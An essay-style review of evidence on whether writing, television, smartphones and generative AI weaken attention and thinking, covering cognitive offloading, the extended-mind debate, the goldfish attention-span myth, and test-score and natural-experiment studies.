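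It is difficult to tell whether earlier alarms were justified, because people seldom measured the effects of new media. Nobody tested a group of Greeks before and after they learned to write, or compared the concentration of novel readers with that of other people in 1779. Sceptics can reply that the descent into barbarism Baillet predicted for Europe would have been obvious without any tests, and that it didn't happen. This rules out very large effects, but smaller ones could easily have gone unnoticed. If a medium lowered a whole generation's sustained attention by 0.2 standard deviations, about 42% of that generation would still score above the previous generation's average.

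Collections of old warnings also tend to include those that now look foolish and leave out those that proved correct, such as warnings about cigarettes and leaded petrol. A sceptic could fairly answer that those products are poisons and that media belong in a separate category, but that leaves a track record of only a handful of media, most of which were never properly tested.

Later generations also judge by different standards, which the medium itself may have helped to change. Few people today read Livy for pleasure, and Knox might have taken this as proof that he was right. Jonathan Swift sneered at "index learning" in 1704, and a review of Blair's book in Times Higher Education concludes that he lost, since everyone now learns this way. People who laugh at an old fear may no longer value what the critics were afraid of losing. The sceptic can say that the new standards are often better,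 and that critics in every period mistake the habits of their own youth for the natural state of the mind. Protzko and Schooler's results lend this some support. But people can stop missing something valuable, so the sceptic still needs to argue that the lost ability no longer matters.

Thamus may have been at least partly right. Memory training has lost its former place in education, and few people now learn speeches or long texts by heart. Writing cannot have been the only cause, since Blair describes seventeenth-century manuals, some two thousand years after Plato, that still told students to memorise the passages they had copied out. Sceptics have two good replies. An adult could presumably still learn the *Iliad* by heart with enough practice, so people may have lost the habit rather than the capacity. Writing also made it possible to keep far more knowledge than anyone could memorise,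 which most people would consider a good exchange. Sceptics who give the second reply, however, accept that the warning was accurate and argue only that the loss was worth it. Anyone who makes the same argument about AI has to explain what people will gain, and whether those who lose the skill will be the ones who benefit.

Finally, technologies differ, and an alarm that was wrong about one could be right about another. Sceptics reply that people have said every new technology is different, as Gruenberg did when she called radio the intruder that no lock could keep out. Orben also thinks each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than people notice. This is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that AI is unprecedented, but it does not rule out specific differences. For example, Socrates objected that a text cannot answer questions, but a chatbot can. His complaint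 about unpractised memory could apply to both texts and chatbots.

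## The case that tools move mental work rather than weaken the mind

The third view holds that a tool changes where mental work happens, as when people write things down instead of memorising them, and that the useful question is what they gain and lose by it. Someone who takes this view can agree with Thamus that writing made people memorise less and still think it left them better off. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives a favourable version, in which writing extended memory, printing spread knowledge, and calculators raised the standard expected of mathematicians.

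Moving mental work to a tool can also be harmful. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) compares technologies with the human mental labour they take over. The abacus is compared with mental arithmetic, and the alarm clock with the knocker-upper, who was paid to wake people by tapping on their windows. Guest argues that a technology is beneficial when it enhances this labour, neutral when it replaces it, and harmful when it displaces it.

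Even reading may involve this kind of exchange. In *Cognitive offloading*, Lenz (2026) quotes Schopenhauer's complaint that when we read, "someone else is thinking for us". Lenz thinks this makes reading sound too passive, but also objects to the idea that people offload thinking only to AI. If reading counts as offloading, the long books that Carr and Wolf want people to keep reading are partly a way of using other people's thinking.

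### Transactive memory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed a theory of how close partners share the work of remembering. Suppose Anna keeps track of birthdays and medical appointments, while Ben knows when the car insurance runs out and how to restart the boiler. When a letter comes from the insurer, Anna hands it to Ben and doesn't try to remember it, because she only needs to remember that Ben knows. Wegner called this transactive memory, a shared memory in which each member knows who holds which information. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), the theory holds that the pair can store and retrieve more than either partner could alone.

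Later researchers measured such systems by how far the partners specialise, how smoothly they coordinate, and how much they trust each other's knowledge. Trust matters because if Ben often gets dates wrong, Anna has to remember them as well.

If the couple separate, Anna will not know when the insurance runs out, but her memory is no worse than before, and she can find out with one phone call. If Ben had also done all the driving for twenty years, Anna might need months of practice to drive confidently again. People who rely on a partner or a tool for facts can usually get those facts again quickly, but a skill takes much longer to rebuild.

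A search engine or chatbot can partly take Ben's place, since its user can remember where to look instead of the answer. But the partnership is less mutual than Anna's with Ben, who knows roughly what she knows and would tell her if the insurer's letter concerned her. Over the years, Anna has also learned which subjects Ben is unreliable on, and this is harder to learn about a chatbot that writes equally fluently about everything.

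Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye about their use of generative AI. Practical experience with it was linked to critical thinking only through dividing the work with the tool and actively reworking its output. This fits the idea that how people share work with the tool matters more than how much they use it. However, the survey was cross-sectional and measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about the students' own behaviour.

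### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, went further than Wegner and argued that some tools are literally part of their users' minds. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining it turned takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

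Clark and Chalmers's best-known example compares how two people find the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga hears about an exhibition there, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks to it. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

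They list four features that make the notebook a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, and they thought the idea of belief applies less well as more of these features are missing. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not count. They expected the internet to lack several of them for most people in 1998. But they saw no reason in principle why another person could not qualify. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto.

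Automatic acceptance is risky. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. The false word met the third condition but not the fourth. This is a good reason to take the fourth condition seriously.

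If Clark and Chalmers are right, unaided performance also becomes harder to interpret. Taking away Otto's notebook would be like removing part of Inga's brain, and nobody would treat her test score afterward as a fair measure of her mind. Critics can object that notebooks are much easier to lose, but Clark and Chalmers answer that sleep and alcohol interrupt the brain too, so what matters is whether a resource is generally available when its owner needs it. By that standard, an unaided test is most informative about situations where the tool is likely to be missing.

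### Is the notebook really part of Otto's thinking?

The main objection is that depending on a tool does not make it part of one's thinking. A pianist cannot perform without a piano, but the piano is not part of the pianist. Otto's notebook may similarly affect his thinking without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this dispute to the earliest responses to Clark and Chalmers, including one by the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa in 2001. Critics have also argued that ink marks mean something only because people interpret them, whereas brain states have meaning without an interpreter.

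Many who reject the extended mind accept what philosophers call embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that the two positions differ over whether parts of the environment can literally be parts of the mind. Someone who holds the embedded view can agree that Otto depends on his notebook all day without counting it as part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never claimed coupling alone was enough. What the piano does would not count as thinking if it happened inside the pianist's head, but the notebook stores and supplies information as memory does. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* summarises this as the view that a resource's function makes it cognitive, wherever it is. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. People explain Inga's walk to the exhibition by her desire to see it and her belief about its address, and Clark and Chalmers think that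 adding the notebook to every explanation of Otto's behaviour takes "one step too many".

This reply deals with the piano, but it makes the argument depend on how closely the notebook resembles memory. If Inga learns that the museum has moved, she will probably also stop expecting to pass her favourite café on the way, but Otto's other entries stay the same until he changes them. It is hard to say how much such differences matter. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) holds that cognition is distributed by degrees, without a sharp boundary. Clark later also gave the brain a special role, calling cognition "organism centered even when it is not organism bound" (quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*).

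People can study the effects of technology without settling this dispute, because both sides agree that Otto can find the museum with his notebook and would struggle without it.

### How people decide what to offload

*Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, takes up the more practical question of when people use an aid instead of their own minds. *Cognitive offloading and its consequences* (Cooperrider, 2026) introduces an interview with Gilbert that covers examples involving no tool, such as counting on one's fingers and tilting one's head to look at a tilted picture.

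Risko and Gilbert argue that people decide whether to offload a mental task to a tool by weighing the effort of each option against how accurate they expect it to be. This depends on metacognition, people's judgements about their own thinking, and these judgements are often wrong. Suppose a shopper needs ten items and would remember nine, but expects to remember only six. She writes a list because she thinks she would otherwise forget four items, when she would forget only one. Another shopper would remember five but expects to remember nine, so he doesn't write a list and forgets five. Both choices were sensible given what the shoppers believed. Choosing to offload is therefore weak evidence that someone is lazy or has a poor memory.

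Misjudgements like the first shopper's could also last a long time, because someone who always writes a list never finds out how much they would have remembered without one. Clark told Frankel that "offloading begets offloading", at least sometimes. Eliav's delegation feedback loop depends on people's abilities declining, but if delegating lowered their confidence instead, they could delegate more and more while their abilities stayed the same.

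Offloading can also weaken memory of the particular information offloaded. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, told Frankel that people almost mentally delete what they have offloaded. A shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home may do worse than one who planned to remember everything.

### Clark on generative AI, and the critics

In 2025 Clark applied the idea of the extended mind to chatbots in *Extending minds with generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued that AI systems can in principle become parts of an extended mind, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep a person's own thinking from degrading when they delegate some of it.

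Such habits might include two that Clark recommended to Frankel: thinking about a subject before turning to AI, and treating the chatbot like a colleague who has great ideas but is sometimes "entirely off the rails". Clark thought it fairly safe to let AI gather publicly available information if the user double-checks the results, but worried that power cuts or cyberattacks could suddenly leave people without services they had come to rely on.

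Clark's advice not to accept a chatbot's answers automatically is in tension with the example of Otto, who automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a chatbot used well does not meet the original conditions and is therefore "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers the term "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed in 2019 for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic acceptance. It warns that users may lose those abilities, become dependent, or be open to manipulation.

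Clark could answer that people sometimes doubt their own memories too, and those memories are still part of the mind. The fourth condition is a bigger problem, because Otto accepted every fact in his notebook before he wrote it down, whereas a chatbot's answer is often new to the person who asked. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a category between creating something intentionally oneself and extending one's mind with a tool. A writer who accepts a chatbot's ending to a half-finished sentence might belong there.

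Clark has also considered whether a chatbot could have an extended mind of its own. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a language model to a searchable database of 58 of Clark's publications, which it used to answer questions about his philosophy. They concluded that this system, Digital Andy, was not an extended AI, so apparently even Clark does not think that consulting an external memory is enough.

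Other critics reject the comparison with older tools because they think chatbots do too much. *Outsourcing cognition* describes notebooks and calculators as scaffolds that support the user's thinking, and chatbots as surrogates that supply finished solutions. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* points out that someone sawing wood still does much of the work, and argues that chatbot users contribute only their input. *The Extracted Mind* (Loock, 2024), published before Clark's article, proposed that advanced tools might extract skills from people instead of extending their minds.

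Critics draw too sharp a contrast between chatbots and older tools. Calculators also supply finished answers, and someone may spend an hour questioning and rewriting a chatbot's draft. Duarte Arias (2025) expects generative AI to replace students' thinking more often than complement it, but argues that students can also use the technology actively. But the critics are right that a chatbot can take over many more kinds of work than a notebook can. Otto still has to decide what to do with an address in his notebook, while a student can ask a chatbot to choose the argument, find the evidence and write the essay.

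### Offloading a task and offloading practice

In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. In their view, handing over a task is often harmless and can extend what a person can do, but it becomes dangerous when it removes the practice through which people learn to reason, write or find errors in code. They therefore recommend measuring what people can do alone separately from what they achieve with AI.

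Clark and Chalmers's theory of the extended mind does not distinguish experts from beginners. Gertler, a philosopher who criticises their argument, illustrates it with a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. On their account, the calculator may be part of her cognitive system whether she is an expert or a beginner.

Suppose an accountant and an eleven-year-old pupil both use the same calculator to find 20% of £1,340, and both get £268. The accountant needs the figure for an invoice. She learned percentages long ago, and she can spend the time she saves deciding whether her client may reclaim the tax. If she mistypes and gets £2,680, she will notice the error at once because she knows that a fifth of a sum cannot be larger than the sum.

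The pupil's teacher doesn't need the answer and set the question so that he would work out that 10% is £134 and then double it. The calculator has removed that step. He may also accept £2,680, because he has not yet developed the sense of size that lets the accountant notice the mistake. His homework could be perfect all term, and his teacher might discover the problem only in a test without calculators.

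But the calculator is not always bad for the pupil. Five years later he might use it to compare the cost of two loans in a lesson about interest, offloading arithmetic he already knows in order to practise something else. The accountant, meanwhile, may gradually lose the judgement she spent years acquiring if she lets an AI system decide which expenses her clients can deduct. Riva and colleagues adopt two terms from research on medical education to describe these risks. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has, as could happen to the accountant, and never-skilling is the failure to acquire it at all, which is the risk for the pupil.

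The distinction is plausible, but the evidence that Riva and colleagues cite for it is thin. It consists mainly of the survey of 666 people that Eliav also cites and a trial in which ChatGPT improved students' essays with no significant difference in what they learned. Neither study directly compared the two kinds of offloading. It can also be hard to tell in advance which tasks are practice, especially at work. If the accountant's firm gives its routine bookkeeping to AI, the partners are spared a chore they mastered decades ago, but the trainees may miss the work that would have taught them to spot a suspicious figure.

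## Have attention and thinking declined over the decades?

The claim that new media have weakened attention needs evidence that attention has declined. Sceptics doubt that it has, while people who think tools move mental work elsewhere would expect some abilities to fade and others to hold steady or improve. Several long-run records are relevant, but most concern attention allocation, and only a few measure attentional capacity.

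### The goldfish claim

No study supports the best-known statistic about attention spans, that the human average fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to eight seconds by 2015, one second less than a goldfish's. King's College London's *Are attention spans really collapsing?* reports that half the people in a British survey believed the eight-second figure.

The figure became famous through a 2015 report by Microsoft Canada's consumer insights team. Microsoft had surveyed 2,000 Canadians and recorded the brain activity of 112 people, but it took the attention spans from a website, Statistic Brain, which cited the National Center for Biotechnology Information, the US National Library of Medicine and the Associated Press. McGinty tried to trace the numbers for the *Wall Street Journal* in *Is Your Attention Span Shorter Than a Goldfish's?* (2017). A senior researcher at the library found no reference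 to them in either scientific body's publications, and the Associated Press could not find an article containing them. Microsoft has since taken its report down, according to American University's *The Myth of the Shrinking Attention Span* (2025).

The goldfish comparison is older than the Microsoft report. The software company Ceros traced it to a February 2002 BBC article, which stated that web browsing could leave people with an attention span of nine seconds, the same as a goldfish. Techdirt's *You Have The Attention Span Of A Goldfish* (2002) made fun of the claim that same month. The BBC article also quoted MIT researcher Ted Selker as saying that browsing could make not concentrating a habit, and a student newspaper soon credited the goldfish comparison to "MIT researchers". Selker told Ceros he had no idea where the BBC got it.

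If both versions were right, the average span fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to nine in 2002, so three quarters of the supposed fall happened in two years, before smartphones or social media were common. It is also unclear what anyone could have measured. Gemma Briggs, a psychologist at the Open University, told the BBC in 2017 that an "average attention span" is pretty meaningless because attention depends on the task. The same person may leave a dull web page after five seconds and then watch a two-hour film. The goldfish's nine seconds have no source either. Felicity Huntingford, who has studied fish behaviour for almost half a century, pointed out that scientists use goldfish to study memory because they can learn and remember.

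Attention could still have declined, even though this statistic is worthless. Edward Vogel, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, told McGinty that he had measured college students for 20 years and found their results "remarkably stable". His measurements are better evidence than the goldfish statistic, although college students don't represent the public as a whole.

### Time on one screen

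Gloria Mark's figures come from watching people work. The usual summary is that people spent about two and a half minutes on one screen before switching in 2004, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds more recently. Mark gave this account in an interview with Capuano for the University of California. But the series combines small studies of different people, and the method changed over time.

| Years | People | Method | Average time before switching |
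|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 staff at one financial firm | A researcher sat behind them and took notes | 2 min 52 s on a PC; 2 min 11 s on any device or paper document |
| 2012 | 13 volunteers at a research organisation | Software logged every change of window | 75.5 s |
| 2016–2021 | Several groups of office workers | Software logs | 44 to 50 s |

The 2004 figures come from González and Mark's *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*. The paper does not give two and a half minutes as the time on a screen, but Mark's *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008), a talk covering 36 people in three organisations, gives that exact figure for PC use. The difference is small. A bigger problem is that a visit from a colleague ended a spell at the computer just as switching to another program might, so the early figures partly reflect how often colleagues interrupted.

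The 2012 figure comes from *A Pace Not Dictated by Electrons* (Mark, Voida and Cardello, 2012). Their software counted every change of window, even when someone just opened an attachment. It may have caught quick glances that a person taking notes would miss, which would lower the average even if nobody worked differently. But the researchers also shadowed the same 13 people, much as González and Mark had done, and found that spells of computer work averaged about 52 seconds, which makes it harder to attribute the whole drop to the software. The jobs in the two studies differed, though, and the observers in 2012 may have divided the day into smaller pieces.

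The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2023) quotes the page of Mark's book that gives the later figures. Two other research groups got similar results from software logs, 50 seconds for 20 software developers and 44 seconds for 50 office workers. So the recent figure is fairly solid for people who work at computers. It also stayed about the same from 2016 to 2021, while phone and social media use was still growing. Perhaps there is a limit to how quickly people can switch and still get anything done.

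Averages like these can mislead, because most spells are short and a few are very long. In the 2012 study the standard deviation was 394 seconds, more than five times the average. Mark found in 2016 that half of all spells lasted less than 40 seconds.

People can also switch windows without changing the subject. Someone writing a budget might switch between a spreadsheet, an email and a draft every few seconds while thinking only about the budget. González and Mark therefore also grouped activities into projects, which they called working spheres, and found that people stayed with one for about 12 minutes at a time. The workers told them that constant switching between devices and conversations was not always bad for their work. The 47-second average does not show whether a worker is busy with one project or keeps abandoning it.

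The best evidence that the figures reflect a change in how people allocate their attention comes from the rest of the 2012 study. After three ordinary days, Mark and colleagues cut off the 13 workers' email for five days. The average time in one window rose from 75.5 to 131.9 seconds, and the number of switches fell from about 37 an hour to 18. Twelve of the workers stayed longer in each window. Some of the rise may have occurred because quick visits to the inbox no longer lowered the average, and the study had no comparison group that kept its email. But people's capacity to concentrate is unlikely to grow by three quarters in a week. The workers could evidently stay in one window longer with less to distract them, which fits Mark's view that habits have changed more than abilities.

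### Public topics and reading for pleasure

Whole populations also seem to move on from topics faster than they used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, used about 43 billion tweets to follow the world's 50 most popular hashtags. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics were about as popular at their peak as before, but rose and fell more steeply.

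The same thing happened to phrases in books over a century, to cinema ticket sales over four decades, and to Google searches and Reddit discussions in the 2010s. It did not happen to citations of scientific papers or visits to Wikipedia pages, perhaps because people look things up there for reasons other than popularity. Smartphones cannot be the whole explanation, since the change in books began long before them.

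Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which topics compete for attention as animal species compete for food. In words, it is roughly

*growth of a topic* = *r* × *present volume* × (1 − *boredom* − *competition*)

where *r* is the rate at which people produce new material. People imitate each other, so a popular topic grows quickly at first. Boredom builds up as they consume recent material about it, and competition depends on how much there is about everything else. When the researchers raised the rates of production and consumption together, topics in the model rose and fell faster but reached the same peaks, as they had on Twitter. Nobody in the model has to become worse at concentrating. If people post twice as many jokes about a football match, everyone will be tired of them sooner.

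This is close to Herbert Simon's argument that plentiful information makes attention scarce. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues distinguish collective attention (what a population discusses or consumes) from the individual attention that psychologists study. Someone may take part in five short-lived Twitter arguments in a day and still read a novel in the evening.

Fewer people now read for pleasure, at least in the United States. In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years of the American Time Use Survey*, Jessica Bone and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 236,000 people's accounts of how they had spent a day. The share who had read for pleasure that day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. This supports the part of Carr's and Mark's case about displacement, although the survey cannot show why people stopped.

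Those who did read spent slightly longer reading than readers had in the past. If everyone were finding it harder to concentrate on a page, these readers might be expected to stop sooner. But the people who found it hardest may have stopped reading altogether, leaving only those who still enjoyed long sessions. Time-use records cannot settle this because they do not measure how well people read.

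### Scores on a concentration test

The most direct evidence on capacity for attention comes from *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023). The Flynn effect is the rise in intelligence test scores from one generation to the next, typically two to four IQ points per decade. To see whether attention had also risen, the paper collected results from 287 groups of healthy people, 21,291 in all, who had taken the same pencil-and-paper test between 1990 and 2021.

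The d2 test consists of lines of the letters *d* and *p* with small dashes above and below them. People get 20 seconds per line to cross out every *d* that has exactly two dashes, and the test takes eight to ten minutes. The main score, concentration performance, is the number of letters someone crosses out correctly minus the number they cross out by mistake. It depends on both selective and sustained attention.

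Adults' concentration performance rose over the period. The year of testing accounted for about 5% of the differences between the groups' average scores, a small effect by the paper's thresholds, although its abstract calls the gains moderate. Children's scores showed no clear trend, but children made more errors in later years, and there were signs that they worked faster. The paper interprets this as a more impulsive way of taking the test.

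Neither change is well established. The adult gain disappeared in an analysis that gave unusual groups less influence. It was also too small to distinguish from chance in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which supplied just over half the groups with concentration scores. The rise in children's errors rests on little more than thirty groups, and it did not appear in the German-speaking countries either. Adults' results on another score from the test, which also penalises missed letters, fell slightly overall. That fall could be due to chance, but one analysis of the German-speaking adults found a clear decline.

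Andrzejewski and colleagues also had to rely on the groups other researchers had tested. If the groups tested in 2015 included more university students than those tested in 2000, the average score could rise without any change in the population. Nearly all the data used for the trends were collected after 2000, so the study provides little evidence about the years before the internet. It does cover the arrival of smartphones, so a large fall in adults' concentration during those years should have been visible.

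Such a fall would have supported Carr's complaint. But crossing out letters for ten minutes, with a fresh start every 20 seconds, is very different from following an argument through three chapters, so we can learn little from the scores about Wolf's deep reading. If the children's extra errors are real, they partly support Haidt, but we can't tell from the test whether phones caused them.

Evidence on other mental abilities is also mixed. Andrzejewski and colleagues cite some studies that found gains in short-term memory and others that found no change or a decline in working memory. *Cross-temporal meta-analysis of Trail Making Test performance (1953-2024)* reports a Flynn effect on a test in which people connect numbered circles as fast as they can, then alternate between numbers and letters. The test rewards quick switching, so scores could improve even if concentration got worse.

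A person's score on one mental test may also predict less about their scores on others than it once did. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* compared two representative samples of German speakers, totaling 1,267 people, on six parts of an intelligence test between 2005 and 2024. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this tendency had weakened considerably. If abilities are becoming more separate, it may make more sense to ask whether each one has declined than whether "thinking" as a whole has.

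### Television as a natural experiment

Trends in test scores cannot isolate the effect of one medium, but the spread of television provided two natural experiments.

Regulation stopped television from expanding in the United States between 1948 and 1952 (Maclean's, *Go ahead, watch some TV*), so some cities had it years before others. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) combined the dates when television reached each city with a survey from 1965. The survey contained the test scores of more than 300,000 students aged 11, 14 and 17 (Tonn, 2006, *Education Report Roundup*).

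Cities that got television early may have been richer, so it would not be enough to compare their students with those elsewhere. Comparing two age groups within each city helps to separate the effect of television from that of wealth. Suppose one city got television in 1948 and another in 1954. The 17-year-olds of 1965 were born around 1948, so they could have watched television before starting school only in the first city. The 11-year-olds were born around 1954 and could have done so in both. If watching television before starting school is harmful, the 17-year-olds should do worse relative to the 11-year-olds in the first city than in the second. A lasting difference in wealth between the cities would affect both age groups and largely cancel out.

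Gentzkow and Shapiro found that each extra year of television before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and they could rule out a drop of more than about 0.03 per year. If the yearly effects add up, four years of television would have raised scores by about 0.08, and a drop of more than about 0.12 can be ruled out. The benefits were clearest for reading and general knowledge, but even there they were only marginally significant. Early television seems to have done these children little harm and may have helped some slightly.

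In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019) used the fact that cable television reached some Norwegian municipalities earlier than others to study its effects. Boys who had more exposure to commercial channels in childhood later scored lower on tests of cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. Girls' graduation rates did not change.

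These results can both be right because the two studies measured the effects of different changes. The American study compared having television with having none, whereas Norwegian families already had public television and cable mainly gave them more to watch, much of it light entertainment. Hernæs and colleagues think cable harmed boys because light entertainment crowded out more stimulating activities. Television displaced reading more among boys than among girls, which may be why girls' graduation rates held up.

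Differences by family background also fit this explanation. In Norway, the harm appeared to be greatest for boys from more educated families, who probably had more books and conversation to lose. In the United States, the benefits were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home or whose mothers had little schooling. American television could teach English to children who heard little of it. The studies also differ in when and how they measured ability, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

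Both results fit better with the third view, that the harm a technology does depends on what it replaces. Neither fits the idea that television simply harms the mind or simply leaves it unharmed. But neither study measured attention, and a child could lose reading practice without becoming more easily distracted.

### Technology use in later life

In *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50 and found that those who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. This association is the opposite of what might be expected if decades of using digital technology gradually weakened the mind.

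A 58% reduction in the odds of impairment is a smaller reduction in the risk. If 20% of people who don't use the technology are impaired, their odds of impairment are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds 58% lower would be 0.105, which means that about 9.5% of users are impaired. The risk falls by slightly more than half in this example, and it would fall by less if impairment were more common.

Benge and Scullin suggest that people may build up a "technological reserve", meaning that using digital technology encourages behaviour that helps preserve their mental abilities. The name recalls cognitive reserve, the idea that education and demanding work help people cope better with damage to the brain. Learning to use a new phone or adapting to a software update is a mental challenge. Video calls and messages can keep people in touch with their families. Reminders and navigation apps may also help someone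 with a failing memory live independently for longer. This last benefit is a form of cognitive offloading, and it could be very valuable without improving the person's unaided memory.

However, the same association could appear even if technology had no effect on cognition. Imagine 1,000 people in their seventies, of whom 200 are impaired. Half of the impaired people use the internet, compared with 70% of the healthy people, because some people give it up when passwords and menus become too confusing. That gives 100 impaired and 560 healthy users, and 100 impaired and 240 healthy non-users. Users would have 57% lower odds of impairment, almost exactly the difference that Benge and Scullin found.

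Wealth, education and health could create a similar pattern, since they make people both more likely to own a computer and less likely to develop dementia. The association remained when the studies adjusted for such differences, which is some evidence for technological reserve. Studies that followed people over time also found slower decline among users. But adjusting for years of education does not fully account for a person's background, and the earliest stages of dementia can make a phone harder to use years before a doctor notices anything.

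The results still count against the view that digital technology causes widespread mental decline in older adults, but they have less bearing on children. People in their late sixties today learned to read, concentrate and find their way around before they owned a computer, like the accountant who learned arithmetic before using a calculator.

### What would settle whether capacity has changed?

To tell whether attention and thinking have declined, researchers would need to give the same test, under the same conditions, to representative samples of people of the same age in different years. The comparison of German speakers in 2005 and 2024 comes close to this for intelligence. Its samples were representative, and the six parts of the test measured the same abilities in both years, so a difference in scores was unlikely to come from a change in how people understood the questions.

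Such a study need not be enormous. About 400 people per year would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per year would give the same chance of detecting 0.1. Countries with compulsory military service may already have enough data, because they test large numbers of young men at about the same age every year. In *Assessing the Flynn effect on attention test performance in Austrian conscripts (2010-2022)*, Bugelnig, Gruber and colleagues (2025) are examining one such set of attention scores, which covers most of the years in which smartphones spread. These data would not cover women, and conscripts may not all try very hard.

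Tests of sustained attention should also last long enough to be difficult. A ten-minute test could miss lapses like those Mackworth's volunteers showed after half an hour. Asking people to read a long printed chapter and answer questions about it would come closer to what worries Carr and Wolf. Paying some of them for good answers would help show whether poor results came from a lack of ability or interest. If payment closed the gap between the generations, the younger readers would still have the capacity but not have been using it.

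## Do smartphones and feeds impair attention?

Experiments can isolate the effect of phones better than long-run trends can, at least over minutes or weeks. Phones might harm attention because alerts interrupt people, even a silent phone distracts its owner, constant internet access weakens concentration, or years of heavy use do lasting damage. There is good evidence that alerts interrupt people, but much weaker evidence of lasting damage.

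### Alerts and interruptions

A phone can distract people who never pick it up. Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) gave students a digit test of sustained attention and sent calls or texts to some of them partway through. Those students did worse than the others even though they did not respond. *Brain Drain* (Ward, Duke and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an unanswered alert makes people think about the message. It also cites evidence that the sound of someone's own phone, unlike the sound of another person's, triggers the same involuntary response as hearing their name.

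Even short interruptions can cause mistakes. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites research in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds led to more errors on a multi-step task.

How much phone use impairs performance depends partly on whether people can set their own pace. Ward and colleagues note that people who use phones while learning new material understand less of it, but that performance does not suffer on self-paced tasks. For example, a student who reads a text message during a lecture may miss two sentences and have no chance to hear them again. If the student is reading a textbook instead, they can go back and reread the paragraph. This takes extra time, which a comprehension test would not show.

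Two field trials changed the alerts on people's own phones. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) asked 221 students to keep alerts on for one period and, for another, to turn them off and keep their phones out of sight. The students reported more inattention and hyperactivity when alerts were on. Fitz and colleagues (2019) delivered notifications in batches and found that people who received them three times a day felt more attentive than people who received them as usual. People who received none gained little and felt more anxious. In both trials, participants rated their own attention and knew what had changed on their phones, so their expectations could explain some of the benefit.

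How often people check their phones may matter more than how long they use them. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* cites a study of French university students in which more notifications predicted poorer focused attention, but screen time did not. *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths* reports a similar result for about 30 adolescents, who picked up their phones an average of 64 times during the school day. Those who picked up their phones more often did worse on a test of cognitive control, but those with more screen time did not.

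This makes sense if interruptions are the problem, since sixty one-minute glances at a phone interrupt homework more often than one hour-long film does. However, both studies are correlational, and restless adolescents may just check their phones more.

### A silent phone on the desk

Ward and colleagues proposed that a phone uses up mental resources even when its owner ignores it, an effect they called "brain drain". In their account, a phone in view automatically attracts attention because phones matter to people so often. Resisting that attraction uses some of the mental capacity people need for their task, so they perform worse.

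Their first experiment randomly assigned 520 students to leave their phones in another room, keep them in a pocket or bag, or put them face down on the desk. Everyone silenced their phones and turned off vibration. The students then took two tests. In the operation span test, which measures working memory, they solved sums while remembering a series of letters. In the other, which measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they completed visual patterns.

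Students with phones on their desks did worst, and students whose phones were in another room did best. Those with phones in a pocket or bag came in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Students most commonly answered "not at all" when asked how often they had thought about their phones. About three quarters thought the phone's location had not affected their performance.

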